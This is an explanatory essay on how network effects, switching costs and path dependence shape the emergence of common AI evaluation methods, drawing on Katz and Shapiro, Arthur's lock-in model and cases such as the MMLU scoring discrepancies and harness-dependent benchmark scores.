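# Network effects, switching costs and lock-in in AI evaluation standards

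## AI evaluation methods as standards

An AI evaluation is a test of what an artificial intelligence system can do or how it tends to behave. A tester gives the system questions or scenarios, then records and scores its responses. Government bodies, AI developers and independent testing organisations have each developed their own methods, and they are now trying to agree on common ones.

Economists have developed theory about how that kind of settling works, using cases such as railway gauges, keyboards and video formats. A network effect is a gain to each user of a method from others using it too. A switching cost is what a user must spend or give up once to change methods. Together they can produce lock-in, a state in which no user gains by switching away from a method on their own, even if all would gain by switching together. Tests of AI models differ from keyboards, so it takes some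 work to see where the theory applies.

### What an evaluation consists of

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) is an alliance of government testing bodies. Its guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), describes the steps of an evaluation. The evaluator first decides why it is testing, because comparing two models and judging whether one of them could help a hacker require different tests. It then defines what to measure, such as a model's ability to answer graduate-level science questions, and picks a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. The test runs on a harness, the software that gives a model tasks and tools and records and scores its answers. A program can check multiple-choice answers against a key. A second language model often grades longer answers, and the Network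 advises evaluators to compare a sample of its grades with human ones.

Before the final run, evaluators do elicitation, which means trying to get the best performance a model is capable of in a test. They rewrite prompts, or let the model reason for longer, and see how the score changes. Doing this on the same questions that produce the published result would inflate it, so the Network recommends splitting the questions into three sets: two to five questions for early experiments, 70 to 80% of the rest for tuning, and 20 to 30% for the final score. On a benchmark of 200 questions, using a quarter for the final score means using about 50. A model that gets 40 of those 50 right scores 80%, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way at the 95% confidence level. Two careful teams that split the questions differently could publish noticeably different scores for the same model by chance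 alone.

An AI evaluation method consists of a test's tasks, software and procedure, and the way its results are reported. Changing any of these can change the score.

Several groups use the results of AI evaluations. Developers run evaluations while building a model, use the results to decide which safeguards it needs and whether to release it, and publish some of them in the "system card" that accompanies a launch. Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also test advanced models, as do outside evaluators. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, estimates that there are only a few dozen outside evaluation organisations worldwide. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, use outside evaluators to confirm their own findings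 and to supply expertise they lack. Regulators need results to decide which duties apply to which models, and buyers need them to choose a product.

These users want different things from a common method. A buyer comparing two models wants both tested under the same settings. An institute worried about misuse wants to measure each model's best performance, which may require a different prompt for each. A fully uniform method would therefore make some evaluations worse. The Network's compromise is to grade outputs the same way every time but let the way of producing them vary with the purpose.

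### Four layers

Agreement on how to test AI can form at four layers.

1. **Task sets.** GPQA-Diamond, a collection of hard multiple-choice science questions, is a current example. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used it as one of three common benchmarks when NIST analysed the scores of 22 leading models in its report AI 800-3.
2. **Software and record formats.** Inspect, a harness from the UK institute, comes with many public benchmarks already installed and logs each run.
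3. **Procedures and reporting guidance.** NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft, AI 800-2, on which the agency took comments until 31 March 2026. NIST itself described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".
4. **Terms and thresholds written into rules.** The European Union's AI Act singles out general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities". Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, expect benchmarks to be of fundamental importance in deciding which models have them.

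Two institutes can agree at one layer and differ at all the others. For example, both may report GPQA-Diamond scores but use different harnesses, prompts and rules about how many attempts a model gets. The terminology is also unsettled, since the Network's guide uses "capability elicitation" for what the NIST draft calls "performance optimisation".

### Standards by use, by procedure and by law

People adopt a de facto standard by using it. Evaluators report GPQA-Diamond scores and install Inspect, for example, though nobody ordered them to. A recognised body issues a de jure standard after a formal procedure. The best-known such body is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which has voting rules and requires balanced representation. Although "de jure" means "by law", most de jure standards are voluntary, as Abdu and Jacobs (2026) point out in *AI Evaluation and the Standards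 Metaphor*.

Formal standardization of AI testing is still at an early stage. NIST has proposed to write a first draft of an international standard, but it intends to leave out prescriptive advice on particular methods because they are changing too fast. Once the draft is in the ISO system, NIST expects to have no more influence over it than a typical contributor.

A legal requirement comes with a penalty. On 10 November 2026 the Australian government announced that it would legislate to require frontier AI companies to allow independent evaluation of their models. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a new regulator and "significant penalties", but there is not yet a draft bill or a threshold for which companies the law would cover. The distinction between a standard and a law can also be unclear, since a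 statute or a court may cite a standard that was originally voluntary.

Much of what evaluators work with does not fit neatly into any of these categories. The NIST draft and the Network's guide come from government bodies, but neither is an ISO standard or binding, so they become standards only to the extent that people follow them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want their own standards body, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. In November 2026, six governments and ten AI companies backed a "Paris call for AI safety and security", which commits them to common technical standards. The US and Chinese governments have not signed, nor have Google and Meta. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, it is not yet clear how anyone will enforce the commitments.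 If nobody does, signatories will keep them only where doing so is in their interest.

### When an agreement holds without penalties

An arrangement is self-enforcing when each party keeps to it out of its own interest, without penalties for leaving. Whether this is possible depends on what a party gets by leaving, and two small games show how large the effect can be.

Suppose two institutes each choose between method X and method Y. If they choose the same one, each can read and reuse the other's results, which is worth 2 to each. If they choose differently, the results do not compare and each gets 0. This is a coordination game. (In each cell, A's payoff comes first.)

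| | B uses X | B uses Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses X** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses Y** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both institutes use X, each gets a payoff of 2. An institute that switches to Y alone gets 0, so neither switches. Both using Y would be equally stable. The payoffs don't determine which of the two they end up using, but once they both use the same one, they don't need a treaty to keep them there. The 2 roughly represents the value of comparability between evaluations, which UK AISI gives as one reason for the institutes to agree on shared guidance.

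Suppose two developers agree to give outside evaluators a month with every new model before release. If both comply, the public trusts both, and each gets a payoff of 3. If only one cuts the month to a week, it reaches the market first and gets 4, and its rival gets 0. If both cut, each gets 1. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

| | B complies | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
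| **A defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gains 1 by defecting, whether B complies (4 against 3) or defects (1 against 0). B reasons the same way, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by complying. A fine of more than 1 for defecting would make complying the better choice, but the agreement would then depend on the fine and no longer be self-enforcing.

Testing time is a point of friction between AI companies and evaluators. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with the model Astra before its public release but got four. AEF-1, a list of minimum operating conditions that several evaluation organisations have voluntarily adopted, puts the time an independent evaluation often needs at 20 business days or more. The Astra case is weaker evidence for the dilemma than it may seem, because OpenAI's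 agreement was with an evaluator, not a rival. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blames the companies' bargaining power over evaluators, which is a different problem from two equals tempting each other. Still, the pressure is in the direction expected from the second table.

Whether the parties face a coordination game or a prisoner's dilemma probably depends on the layer of the evaluation. Record formats look like a coordination game, because a log file that nobody else can open is of little use to anyone. Testing time and the choice of which scores to publish look more like a prisoner's dilemma. In some mixed cases, everyone wants a common method but each party wants it to be their own.

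### Departures by groups, by newcomers and in secret

Both tables show only whether one party would leave by itself, but a standard that many organisations use for years has to withstand more than one party's incentive to leave.

If ten institutes use the same evaluation method and each gets 1 point for every other institute using its method, each has 9 points. Suppose a newer method appears that gives each institute using it an extra 7 points. An institute that switches alone would get only 7, so it stays. Two switching together would get 8 each, and three would get 9, the same as before. Four would get 10 each, so they would switch. Whether the old method stays in use therefore depends a good deal on how easily the institutes can plan a joint move, which may be welcome because it is the way out of lock-in.

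Newcomers have no past results or trained staff tied to the common method. For an eleventh institute, joining the ten is worth 10 and starting on the newer method is worth 7, so it joins. But if it wants to compare its results with only five of the ten, joining is worth 5 and it chooses the newer method. The Network wrote its guide for both current and prospective outside evaluators. Including prospective evaluators makes sense on this reasoning, because they have the least to lose by choosing another method.

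Departures from a common method are hardest to withstand when nobody can see them. In the earlier example, two institutes each get a benefit of 2 from a common method. Suppose this is what remains after subtracting 1 for the work of following the method in full. An institute that openly drops the method gets 0. One that skips the work but keeps the method's name on its reports gets 3, for as long as the other institute believes it. Each institute can therefore do better by secretly abandoning the method than by following it, even though the payoffs for honest behaviour have not changed.

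This can easily happen in AI evaluation, and not always in bad faith. Reports that name the same benchmark can differ in how long the model reasoned, how many attempts it had, whether its safeguards were on and which model graded the answers. Companies that serve the same model may also run it with different memory limits or in a compressed form that performs worse. The Network asks evaluators to keep full logs of inputs and outputs, along with the model version, the code version and every relevant setting. These logs help other parties only if they can see them. SecureBio's shortened test is public knowledge because the evaluator disclosed its working conditions under AEF-1.

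### Are evaluations standards at all?

Amina Abdu and Abigail Jacobs, both at the University of Michigan, think that calling AI evaluations standards does harm and gives them an authority they have not earned. Following NIST, they define a standard as an agreed way to carry out a technical process, which subject experts develop and a recognised professional body typically approves. They argue that AI evaluations are mostly ad hoc and often come from the firms whose products they measure. They also object that AI evaluations come first and take the place of a standard nobody has agreed on, whereas in other fields people first deliberate over a standard and then use evaluations to check whether a product meets it. New benchmarks keep appearing, with little consensus about which suits which purpose, so a company can choose the ones that make its products look good.

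This is hard to dispute as a description of how companies use benchmarks, but the contrast with other standards is not sharp enough to support the argument. Abdu and Jacobs themselves note that small consortia of private firms began writing standards quickly around the 1980s by skipping the wider deliberation, and people still call the results standards.

The economics of coordination does not depend on the disputed legitimacy of evaluation methods. Network effects arise when a method is worth more to each user as others use it, and lock-in also requires switching costs. Neither condition depends on how fairly or expertly the method was made, just as drivers would keep to one side of the road even if a coin toss had picked it.

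Wide use of a benchmark does not show that it is good. A benchmark specifies how to measure a model but not what score is good enough, so it is more like an agreed unit of length than a building code. Ten institutes could all have sound, self-interested reasons to keep using the same method and still learn little about whether a model is safe to release. A method's stability also does not show who had a say in it, which is the question Abdu and Jacobs care about most.

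Their complaint about picking and choosing also raises a problem for the network-effects argument. If every common benchmark strongly attracted further users, a few should have crowded out the rest. The steady stream of new benchmarks suggests that this attraction is weak for task sets, or that something keeps breaking it, such as models reaching the top of the scale. A developer deciding which scores to publish is also closer to a prisoner's dilemma, since full reporting leaves it exposed to a rival that reports selectively. But the essay's evidence concerns benchmarks and what companies claim for them, and it hardly covers shared software and log formats, where the case for treating evaluation methods as coordination standards is strongest.

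## Why a method gains value as others use it

A common method's appeal to new users depends on what each user gains from the others. Economists have a simple model of this, and most of it applies to AI evaluation.

### Katz and Shapiro's model

*Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) divides a product's value to a buyer into r, what the product is worth to that buyer by itself, and v(y), the extra value the buyer gets if y people are on the same network. The buyer picks the product with the highest r + v(y) − p, where p is the price, or buys nothing if every total is negative.

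Buyers have to choose before they know how big each network will be, so y is their guess at its size. Katz and Shapiro count an outcome as an equilibrium only if these guesses turn out to be right, and find that several different sets of guesses can meet this condition. If buyers expect one firm to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and it does dominate. Its rival could have dominated instead, with the same costs and the same tastes, if buyers had expected it to.

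This happens only when the products do not all work together. If they do, there is a single network and the model has a single equilibrium. A firm with a large network or a strong reputation tends to oppose compatibility, even when buyers and firms as a whole would gain from it, while a firm with a small network tends to favour it.

For an evaluation method, r is how well the method measures what an evaluator wants to know, and v(y) is what the evaluator gains from y others using it. Price matters less, because the main harnesses are free. But evaluators still have to guess y, since an institute that builds a set of tests this year does not know who else will be using them when it publishes.

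### Ten evaluators and two methods

Suppose ten evaluators each use one of two methods, and each gains 1 unit of value for every other evaluator on the same method. The old method is also worth 3 units more than the new one regardless of how many evaluators use it, perhaps because its questions are better.

If all ten use the old method, each gets 9 + 3 = 12. Anyone who switches to the new one alone gets 0, so nobody switches. If all ten use the new method, each gets 9. Anyone who switches back alone gets only the old method's own worth of 3, so nobody switches back. Both outcomes are stable, although everyone would be better off by 3 with the old method.

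Suppose six evaluators use the new method and four use the old. An evaluator using the old method gets 3 from the method itself and 3 from its other three users, for a total of 6. Switching would also give 6, so there is no reason to switch. If seven already use the new method, staying gives 3 + 2 = 5 and switching gives 7. Seven users is the new method's critical mass, the smallest number at which the remaining evaluators gain by joining.

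The same reasoning works for other numbers. Let b be the benefit from each additional user of the same method, g the old method's advantage apart from its number of users, and k the number of others already on the new method. Staying is worth g + b(9 − k) and moving is worth bk, so moving is better once k is greater than 4.5 + g/(2b).

| Benefit per other user (b) | Old method's own advantage (g) | Others who must already use the new method |
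|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 1 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 | 9 | no number is enough |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 8 |
| 0.25 | 3 | no number is enough |
| 1 | −3 (the new method is better) | 4 |

Only the ratio of g to b matters. As the benefit from other users grows, the threshold falls towards 5, a bare majority of the other nine, and the quality of the methods matters less. Where the benefit is small or the quality gap is large, the better method wins regardless of what anyone expects. The last row is worrying for anyone who wants evaluations to improve, because even when the new method is better by 3, nobody switches until four others have.

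If each evaluator expects at least seven of the others to choose the new method, they all choose it immediately, without waiting to see what the others do, and the expectation comes true. In this model, a government institute could change which method people use just by announcing its choice, provided evaluators believe the others will follow.

The example assumes that the ninth fellow user is worth as much as the first, and this simplification matters. Katz and Shapiro assume instead that v(y) rises more and more slowly, which seems right for evaluation. The first independent rerun of a score is more useful for deciding whether to trust it than the tenth. Suppose each evaluator gains 1 from each of the first four fellow users and nothing from any beyond that, and the two methods are equally good. If five evaluators use each method, everyone already has the full benefit of 4 and nobody gains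 by moving, so diminishing benefits allow two camps to persist. In the original example, somebody would move, because five fellow users are better than four, and the rest would follow.

Their buyers also purchase at most one brand, whereas a developer can report a dozen benchmarks in the same system card and add a new one without giving up the old. This makes one task set less likely to crowd out the others, which fits the evidence. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a shared database of evaluation results that covers 2,273 benchmarks in 31 reporting formats. A few benchmarks are far more popular than the rest, but the top 25 account for barely a quarter of the results. The database depends on what contributors sent in, so it is only a rough guide to what evaluators use.

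### Direct and indirect effects

Katz and Shapiro's example of a direct effect is the telephone, which is worth more to each owner when more people have one. In evaluation, people who use the same method can compare their results and check each other's. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a review of 40 technical reports on open-weight language models, found that 22 took some or all of their comparison scores from other reports, while only eight reran the rival models under a single setup. Borrowing scores saves money. Batzner and colleagues conservatively estimate that rerunning everything in their database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. But a comparison with borrowed scores is fair only if both teams tested in the same way.

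Checking developers' reported scores also requires a shared benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, tested leading models on the GPQA science questions and found no significant difference from the scores their developers had published. Such a test can miss small exaggerations, but Epoch could check for large ones only because it and the developers used a common set of questions.

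An indirect effect comes from the other things people make for a popular product. Katz and Shapiro give the example of a personal computer, which attracts more software as more people buy it. A harness similarly attracts benchmarks. Inspect and Moonshot, a harness from Singapore, both come with many benchmarks, while an evaluator who writes a harness from scratch has to add each one separately. Epoch AI runs its own evaluations on Inspect, although a British government institute wrote it. When Batzner and colleagues built tools to translate results into their format, they began with three widely used harnesses, including Inspect.

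Katz and Shapiro's third case is after-sales service. Foreign carmakers at first sold fewer cars because buyers knew their service networks were sparse. In evaluation, the counterparts to a service network are staff who already know a harness and auditors who can read its logs. A similar effect in evaluation is plausible, but the case for it rests more on analogy than on data.

Direct effects are strongest for task sets, out of the four layers at which agreement can form, because scores on different questions are hard to compare. They are also strong for procedures, since two teams can use the same questions but follow different procedures and get scores that aren't comparable. Indirect effects are strongest for software and record formats. Running two harnesses also means maintaining two sets of code, so evaluators have more reason to settle on one. Shared procedures make it easier to train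 staff and auditors. When rules share terms and thresholds, much of the direct gain goes to developers, who could use one test result to satisfy several regulators.

### What incompatible methods cost

The best-known demonstration came in 2023 and involved MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Users of a public leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three implementations of the test: the original code, Stanford University's HELM, and the leaderboard's own choice, a harness from the nonprofit EleutherAI.

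| Model | Original | HELM | EleutherAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

The prompts differed only slightly, but the scoring differed more. The original code took whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gave the highest probability. HELM let the model generate any text and marked it wrong unless it was the right letter. EleutherAI's code compared the probabilities of the full answers, including both the letter and the words after it. As a result, LLaMA-65B beat Falcon-40B by about 7 points on two of the implementations and lost by about 4 on the third, so readers could not tell which model was better from a score labeled only "MMLU".

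Volunteers soon changed EleutherAI's code to match the original. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) introduced a separate leaderboard with standard prompts because published MMLU scores were still hard to compare.

More recent tests have the same problem. The Decoder reports that in an analysis by Epoch AI, one model's score on GPQA-Diamond varied between 74% and 80% depending on the configuration. Popular benchmark libraries even differ in their default setting for how randomly a model chooses words.

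The gap is often small. *dQwen3.5* (2026), a paper introducing a set of language models, rescored other teams' models on one harness and compared the results with the published scores. Across 18 evaluations, the median difference was about 2 points, but on two coding tests it was about 13. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, found much larger gaps when they audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. A single choice in the testing software could move a model's score by more than 80 points. When they standardised those choices, nine of the ten models moved at least three ranks on at least one benchmark.

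The harness probably matters most for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked at scores on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks. The six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other on a standard harness. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on that harness and 55.4% on Anthropic's own, Claude Code. That 9.5-point difference is about twice the spread between the six models, but the ratio may not be typical because Zhang, Xu and colleagues picked examples that support their position.

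People do compare scores from different harnesses, and the results can be misleading. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for the model on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments. Astra got 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on one that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the comparison that spread, which TNW had itself published, was 99.9% against 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the standard harness, where Astra's lead was about 55 points. That is still very large, but many readers saw a lead of 92.

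Readers often cannot tell whether two scores are comparable. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) examined 5,079 results on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark related to MMLU, and found that 98% lacked at least one detail needed to reproduce them. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, found that none of eight papers on agent benchmarks fully specified the software environment. Even scores produced with the same harness may not be comparable. When Batzner and colleagues reran HELM benchmarks, they could not compare one of them because the order of the data had changed and the same recipe selected different examples.

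The number of people using a method in compatible ways can be much smaller than the number who use its name. If ten evaluators report the same benchmark but split into groups of four, three and three with incompatible setups, each has only two or three compatible fellow users. If each fellow user adds a benefit of 1, evaluators in the largest group get 3 instead of the 9 they would get if all ten shared a setup.

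### Network effects in official guidance

The Network's guide, published in July 2026, says that evaluators choosing a benchmark should consider whether others have already reported results on it. Earlier results help to validate new ones and put them in context. This advice reflects v(y), since each evaluator who publishes a result on a benchmark gives the next one a further reason to choose it.

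The advice is only one of several practical considerations, along with labour, computing cost and whether the benchmark works with many kinds of AI system. The guide first asks evaluators to document what a benchmark measures and assess its quality, so r comes before v(y). An evaluator who followed that order would not pick a poor benchmark just because it was popular.

The guide also describes another advantage of established benchmarks. Evaluators can find out whether a company is serving them a degraded version of a model by comparing a few early results with published scores. A new benchmark has no published scores, so its first users cannot make this check. The guide recommends shared software as well, because it reduces the errors evaluators make when writing their own. However, a mistake in shared software affects everyone who uses it.

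### When a second method is worth more

Berriche and colleagues found such a mistake in RedSage-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Its software stopped each model's output at the first line break. Qwen3.6 puts a line break in its reasoning before it gives an answer, so the software recorded empty answers. Fixing this raised the model's score by 85.9 points. Ten evaluators using the original software would have agreed that Qwen3.6 knew almost nothing about security.

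Answer keys can be wrong too. The same audit flagged questions where the models' answers differed from the key, and an automated checker confirmed errors in 238 of the 998 it examined. The checker examined only flagged questions, so the overall error rate is probably much lower. Everyone who uses those benchmarks scores models against the same wrong answers.

The MMLU episode supports having independent implementations as well as comparable scores. People noticed the low LLaMA scores because Meta had used different code. If everyone had used EleutherAI's version, there would have been no second set of scores to compare. Similarly, OpenAI thought GPT-5.6 Sol's ARC-AGI-3 scores were puzzlingly low and tried its own harness, as it explains in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI gains from high scores, so its account calls for some caution,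 but ARC Prize later published Astra's results on both kinds of harness.

How useful a second method is depends on the question. Suppose a method's score for a model has two errors, each typically 6 points. One is the same every time anyone uses the method, and the other varies by chance from run to run. A single result has a typical error of about 8.5 points (the square root of 36 + 36). Averaging ten results from the method reduces the chance error to about 2 points but leaves the fixed error, for a total of about 6.3. Averaging one result from each of two unrelated methods with errors of this size gives a total of about 6.0. For estimating what one model can do, two independent methods are slightly better than ten repetitions of the same one.

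The answer can be the opposite for ranking two models. If a shared method is wrong by the same amount for both, subtracting one score from the other removes the error. The remaining error comes only from chance and is typically about 8.5 points with one run per model. Testing each model with a different method would raise the typical error to 12 points.

Independence therefore matters more than comparability when an evaluator needs to know whether a model has a dangerous ability and false reassurance would be harmful. Comparability matters more to a buyer choosing between models, or to someone tracking progress over time. But comparisons are reliable only if the method's errors affect all the models alike, and the line-break error affected only one of the ten models tested. When a method's errors differ between models, evaluators need a second method even to rank them.

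A second method may add little. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 (1 would mean identical rankings), so another benchmark will often rank models in much the same order. Two methods can also disagree without either being in error. Berriche and colleagues found two pairs of similar cybersecurity tasks that ranked models quite differently, largely because one task in each pair gave partial credit or accepted alternative names and the other did not.

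An evaluator can keep both benefits by running the common method and another one. Zhang and colleagues accept a single fixed harness as a valid way to compare models, but they point out that its design may suit some models better than others. Their alternative is to test every model on several harnesses and report how much the scores vary. Extra runs cost more, and a small evaluator may be able to afford only one. ARC Prize's two Astra runs cost about $26,000 and $19,000.

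An evaluator with money for one run will usually choose the common method, even when the group would benefit if someone used a different one. Suppose ten evaluators share a method and each gains 1 from every other user. If one leaves to use a different method, it loses 9 and each of the others loses 1, a total of 18. Suppose it then finds an error in the common method, and knowing about the error is worth 2 to each of the ten. The group gains 20, for a net gain of 2, but the evaluator that found the error has a net loss of 7. It would need a payment of more than 7 to do the work, and the other nine, each better off by 1, could together offer at most 9.

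## How early choices can decide which method wins

In the ten-evaluator example, either method could become the common one, and the payoffs alone did not determine which. Katz and Shapiro argued that the result depends on what people expect, while the economist W. Brian Arthur argued that it can depend on who happens to choose first. Economists call it path dependence when an outcome depends on the order of earlier choices and not only on the merits of the options.

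Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) gives the best-known version of the model. Page, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, puts its citations at over 13,000. The model's assumptions are easiest to see in Arthur's 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*.

### Arthur's model

Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. Adopters arrive one at a time, as their old equipment wears out, and must make an immediate and permanent choice. Two types of adopter are equally common: R-types, who prefer A, and S-types, who prefer B. Both types get more from a technology the more people have already chosen it.

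| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| **R-type** | aR + r·nA | bR + r·nB |
| **S-type** | aS + s·nA | bS + s·nB |

Here nA and nB are the numbers of people who have already chosen each technology. The terms aR, bR, aS and bS are what each technology is worth to each type without any other users, and r and s are what each earlier user adds. R-types prefer A, so aR is greater than bR. S-types prefer B, so bS is greater than aS.

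An S-type chooses A anyway if aS + s·nA is greater than bS + s·nB. Rearranging this gives

nA − nB > (bS − aS)/s.

S-types choose A once its lead in users exceeds their preference for B divided by the benefit from each earlier user. R-types already choose A, so from then on every adopter chooses A and its lead keeps growing. Arthur calls this lock-in. B locks in the same way if its lead passes a similar threshold.

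Before either technology reaches its barrier, each R-type adds one to A's lead and each S-type takes one away. Arthur imagines an observer who knows everything about the adopters except the order in which they will arrive. To this observer, A's lead follows a random walk, moving up or down by one with equal probability as each adopter arrives.

Suppose an S-type values B at 4 more than A, an R-type values A at 4 more than B, and each earlier user of a method adds 1 to its value for both types. When one method leads by exactly 4 users, an adopter whose taste favors the other method is indifferent, and we can assume they follow their taste. Once the lead reaches 5, both types choose the leading method, so the outcome is locked in.

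With the same ten adopters, five of each type, the result depends on the order in which they arrive. If the five R-types arrive first, A has a lead of 5 and all five S-types choose it too, so A wins 10–0. If the S-types arrive first, B wins 10–0. If the two types alternate, the result is 5–5.

If arrivals are random, like coin tosses, lock-in takes 25 of them on average. Each arrival increases the square of the lead by an average of 1, and lock-in happens when either method leads by 5, so the square must reach 25. Half of all runs finish by the 19th arrival, but a few take much longer.

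| Taste divided by benefit per user | Lead needed | Average arrivals until lock-in | Chance of lock-in within ten arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 97% |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 68% |
| 4 | 5 | 25 | 22% |
| 9 | 10 | 100 | 0.2% |

Early arrivals have a large influence. Before anyone has chosen, A and B each have a 50% chance of winning. If the first three arrivals all happen to be R-types, A needs a further net gain of 2 while B needs one of 8, and A's chance rises to 80%. Strong tastes also help. If B needs a lead of 10 to win over R-types but A needs only 5 to win over S-types, A wins two times in three. (The 1983 paper and a later restatement, *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, both appear to print the formula for these odds the wrong way round.)

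So far, luck has decided the winner, but the result hasn't been bad because the two technologies are equally good overall. The result can be worse if they improve at different rates as people adopt them. Suppose everyone has the same tastes, A is worth 10 plus 1 for each earlier user, and B is worth 8 plus 2 for each earlier user. The first adopter chooses A because 10 is more than 8. The second also chooses A, which is now worth 11 while B is still worth 8, and everyone after that does the same. After 20 adoptions, A is worth 30 to the next person, but B would have been worth 48 if the first 20 had chosen it. Each person chose sensibly, but nearly all of them would have been better off if everyone had chosen B.

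The timing of any intervention matters a great deal in this model. With the ratio of 4, a subsidy of just over 1 would get an S-type to choose B when A leads by 5. When A leads by 50, the subsidy would have to be more than 46. Arthur advises a government that clearly favours one method to support that method at the start.

Early choices don't decide which technology wins when popularity makes a technology less valuable. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which gets more expensive as the good dam sites run out. Adopters then move towards whichever technology is behind, and the market ends up split almost evenly.

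### Ten institutes instead of an endless queue

Arthur's proof that one technology must eventually win assumes an infinite supply of adopters, and he notes that lock-in is no longer certain when the supply is finite. The Network has ten members. If they arrived one at a time with a ratio of 4, the chance of lock-in would be only 22%. Otherwise, both methods would still be in use when the last member chose, and the final split would be 5–5, 6–4 or 7–3. Even if lock-in happened, it might come at the ninth arrival and affect only the last member's choice.

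Much larger groups can also run out of adopters before lock-in. In *Competing Technologies*, Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar (2010) simulated Arthur's model with 10,000 adopters. Each adopter valued their favourite at 0.8 and the alternative at 0.2, and each earlier user of an option added 0.01 to its value. A lead of 60 users (0.6/0.01) cancels out an adopter's preference, so lock-in needs a lead of 61, which takes about 3,700 arrivals on average. Their ten runs tended towards lock-in, as Arthur predicted. When they halved the benefit per user to 0.005, lock-in often did not occur.

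This is because halving the benefit doubles the ratio in the formula to 120 and roughly quadruples the average wait to about 14,600 arrivals, which is more than the whole population. By my calculation, about 5% of runs would still be undecided after 10,000 arrivals with the original benefit, and about 55% with half the benefit.

Lock-in also became rare when Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar made their adopters less responsive to small differences. In one version, people could not perceive a lead smaller than 5% of the market, so they followed their own taste when the lead was that small. This prevented lock-in in nine runs out of ten. A lead of 61 people is 5% of a market of 1,220 but well under 1% of a market of 10,000, where an adopter who sees only market shares may miss it. The results were similar when people abandoned their favourite only for a gain of at least 5%.

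Lock-in was hard to undo, though. After A had taken two-thirds of the market, making B about ten times as attractive did not help it recover. B did recover when S-types no longer benefited from other users at all.

### When adopters are large, look ahead and talk

Arthur's model treats all adopters as the same size, but some institutes count for more because they publish more results or supply software that others use. If each of these institutes counts as three ordinary users and two of them choose the same method at the start, that method leads by 6 and is locked in after two choices. Having few members makes lock-in less likely, but having large members makes it more likely, and it isn't obvious which effect is stronger for the Network.

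The adopters in the model also look only at past choices. This may be reasonable for someone buying a machine, but adopters of a standard also have to guess who will join later, as they do in Katz and Shapiro's model. Arthur wrote in 1983 that such expectations could become self-fulfilling "even if founded on very little", and he added in the 1989 article that rational expectations can make lock-in more likely.

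People who look ahead can also avoid a bad outcome, especially if they can talk to each other. In the example where B improves faster than A, the adopters could agree at the start to choose B, but they would need to know this about B, and someone would need to go first. *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (Heggedal, Helland and Neset Joslin, 2016) reports a laboratory test of a model in which players cannot reverse a move and only they know how much they would gain from it. Players followed others much as the theory predicts, but they were more reluctant to lead than it predicts. A government institute that commits to a method early may therefore influence others partly because none of them then has to go first.

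Adopters in Arthur's model keep their first choice for good, but an AI developer can change benchmarks with its next release. Early choices of task set are therefore less binding than the model implies. The model fits shared software better, since a team that has built its tests on one harness has a reason to keep using it.

### David's account of the QWERTY keyboard

The most famous supposed case of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) begins with Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. The metal bars on his machine jammed if a typist struck keys in quick succession, and the typist could not see the page to notice. Sholes spent years rearranging the keys from their original alphabetical order to reduce the jams. In 1873 the arms maker Remington took over manufacturing and finished the layout. Its mechanics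 moved the R to the top row so that a salesman could quickly type the brand name, TYPE WRITER, using only that row.

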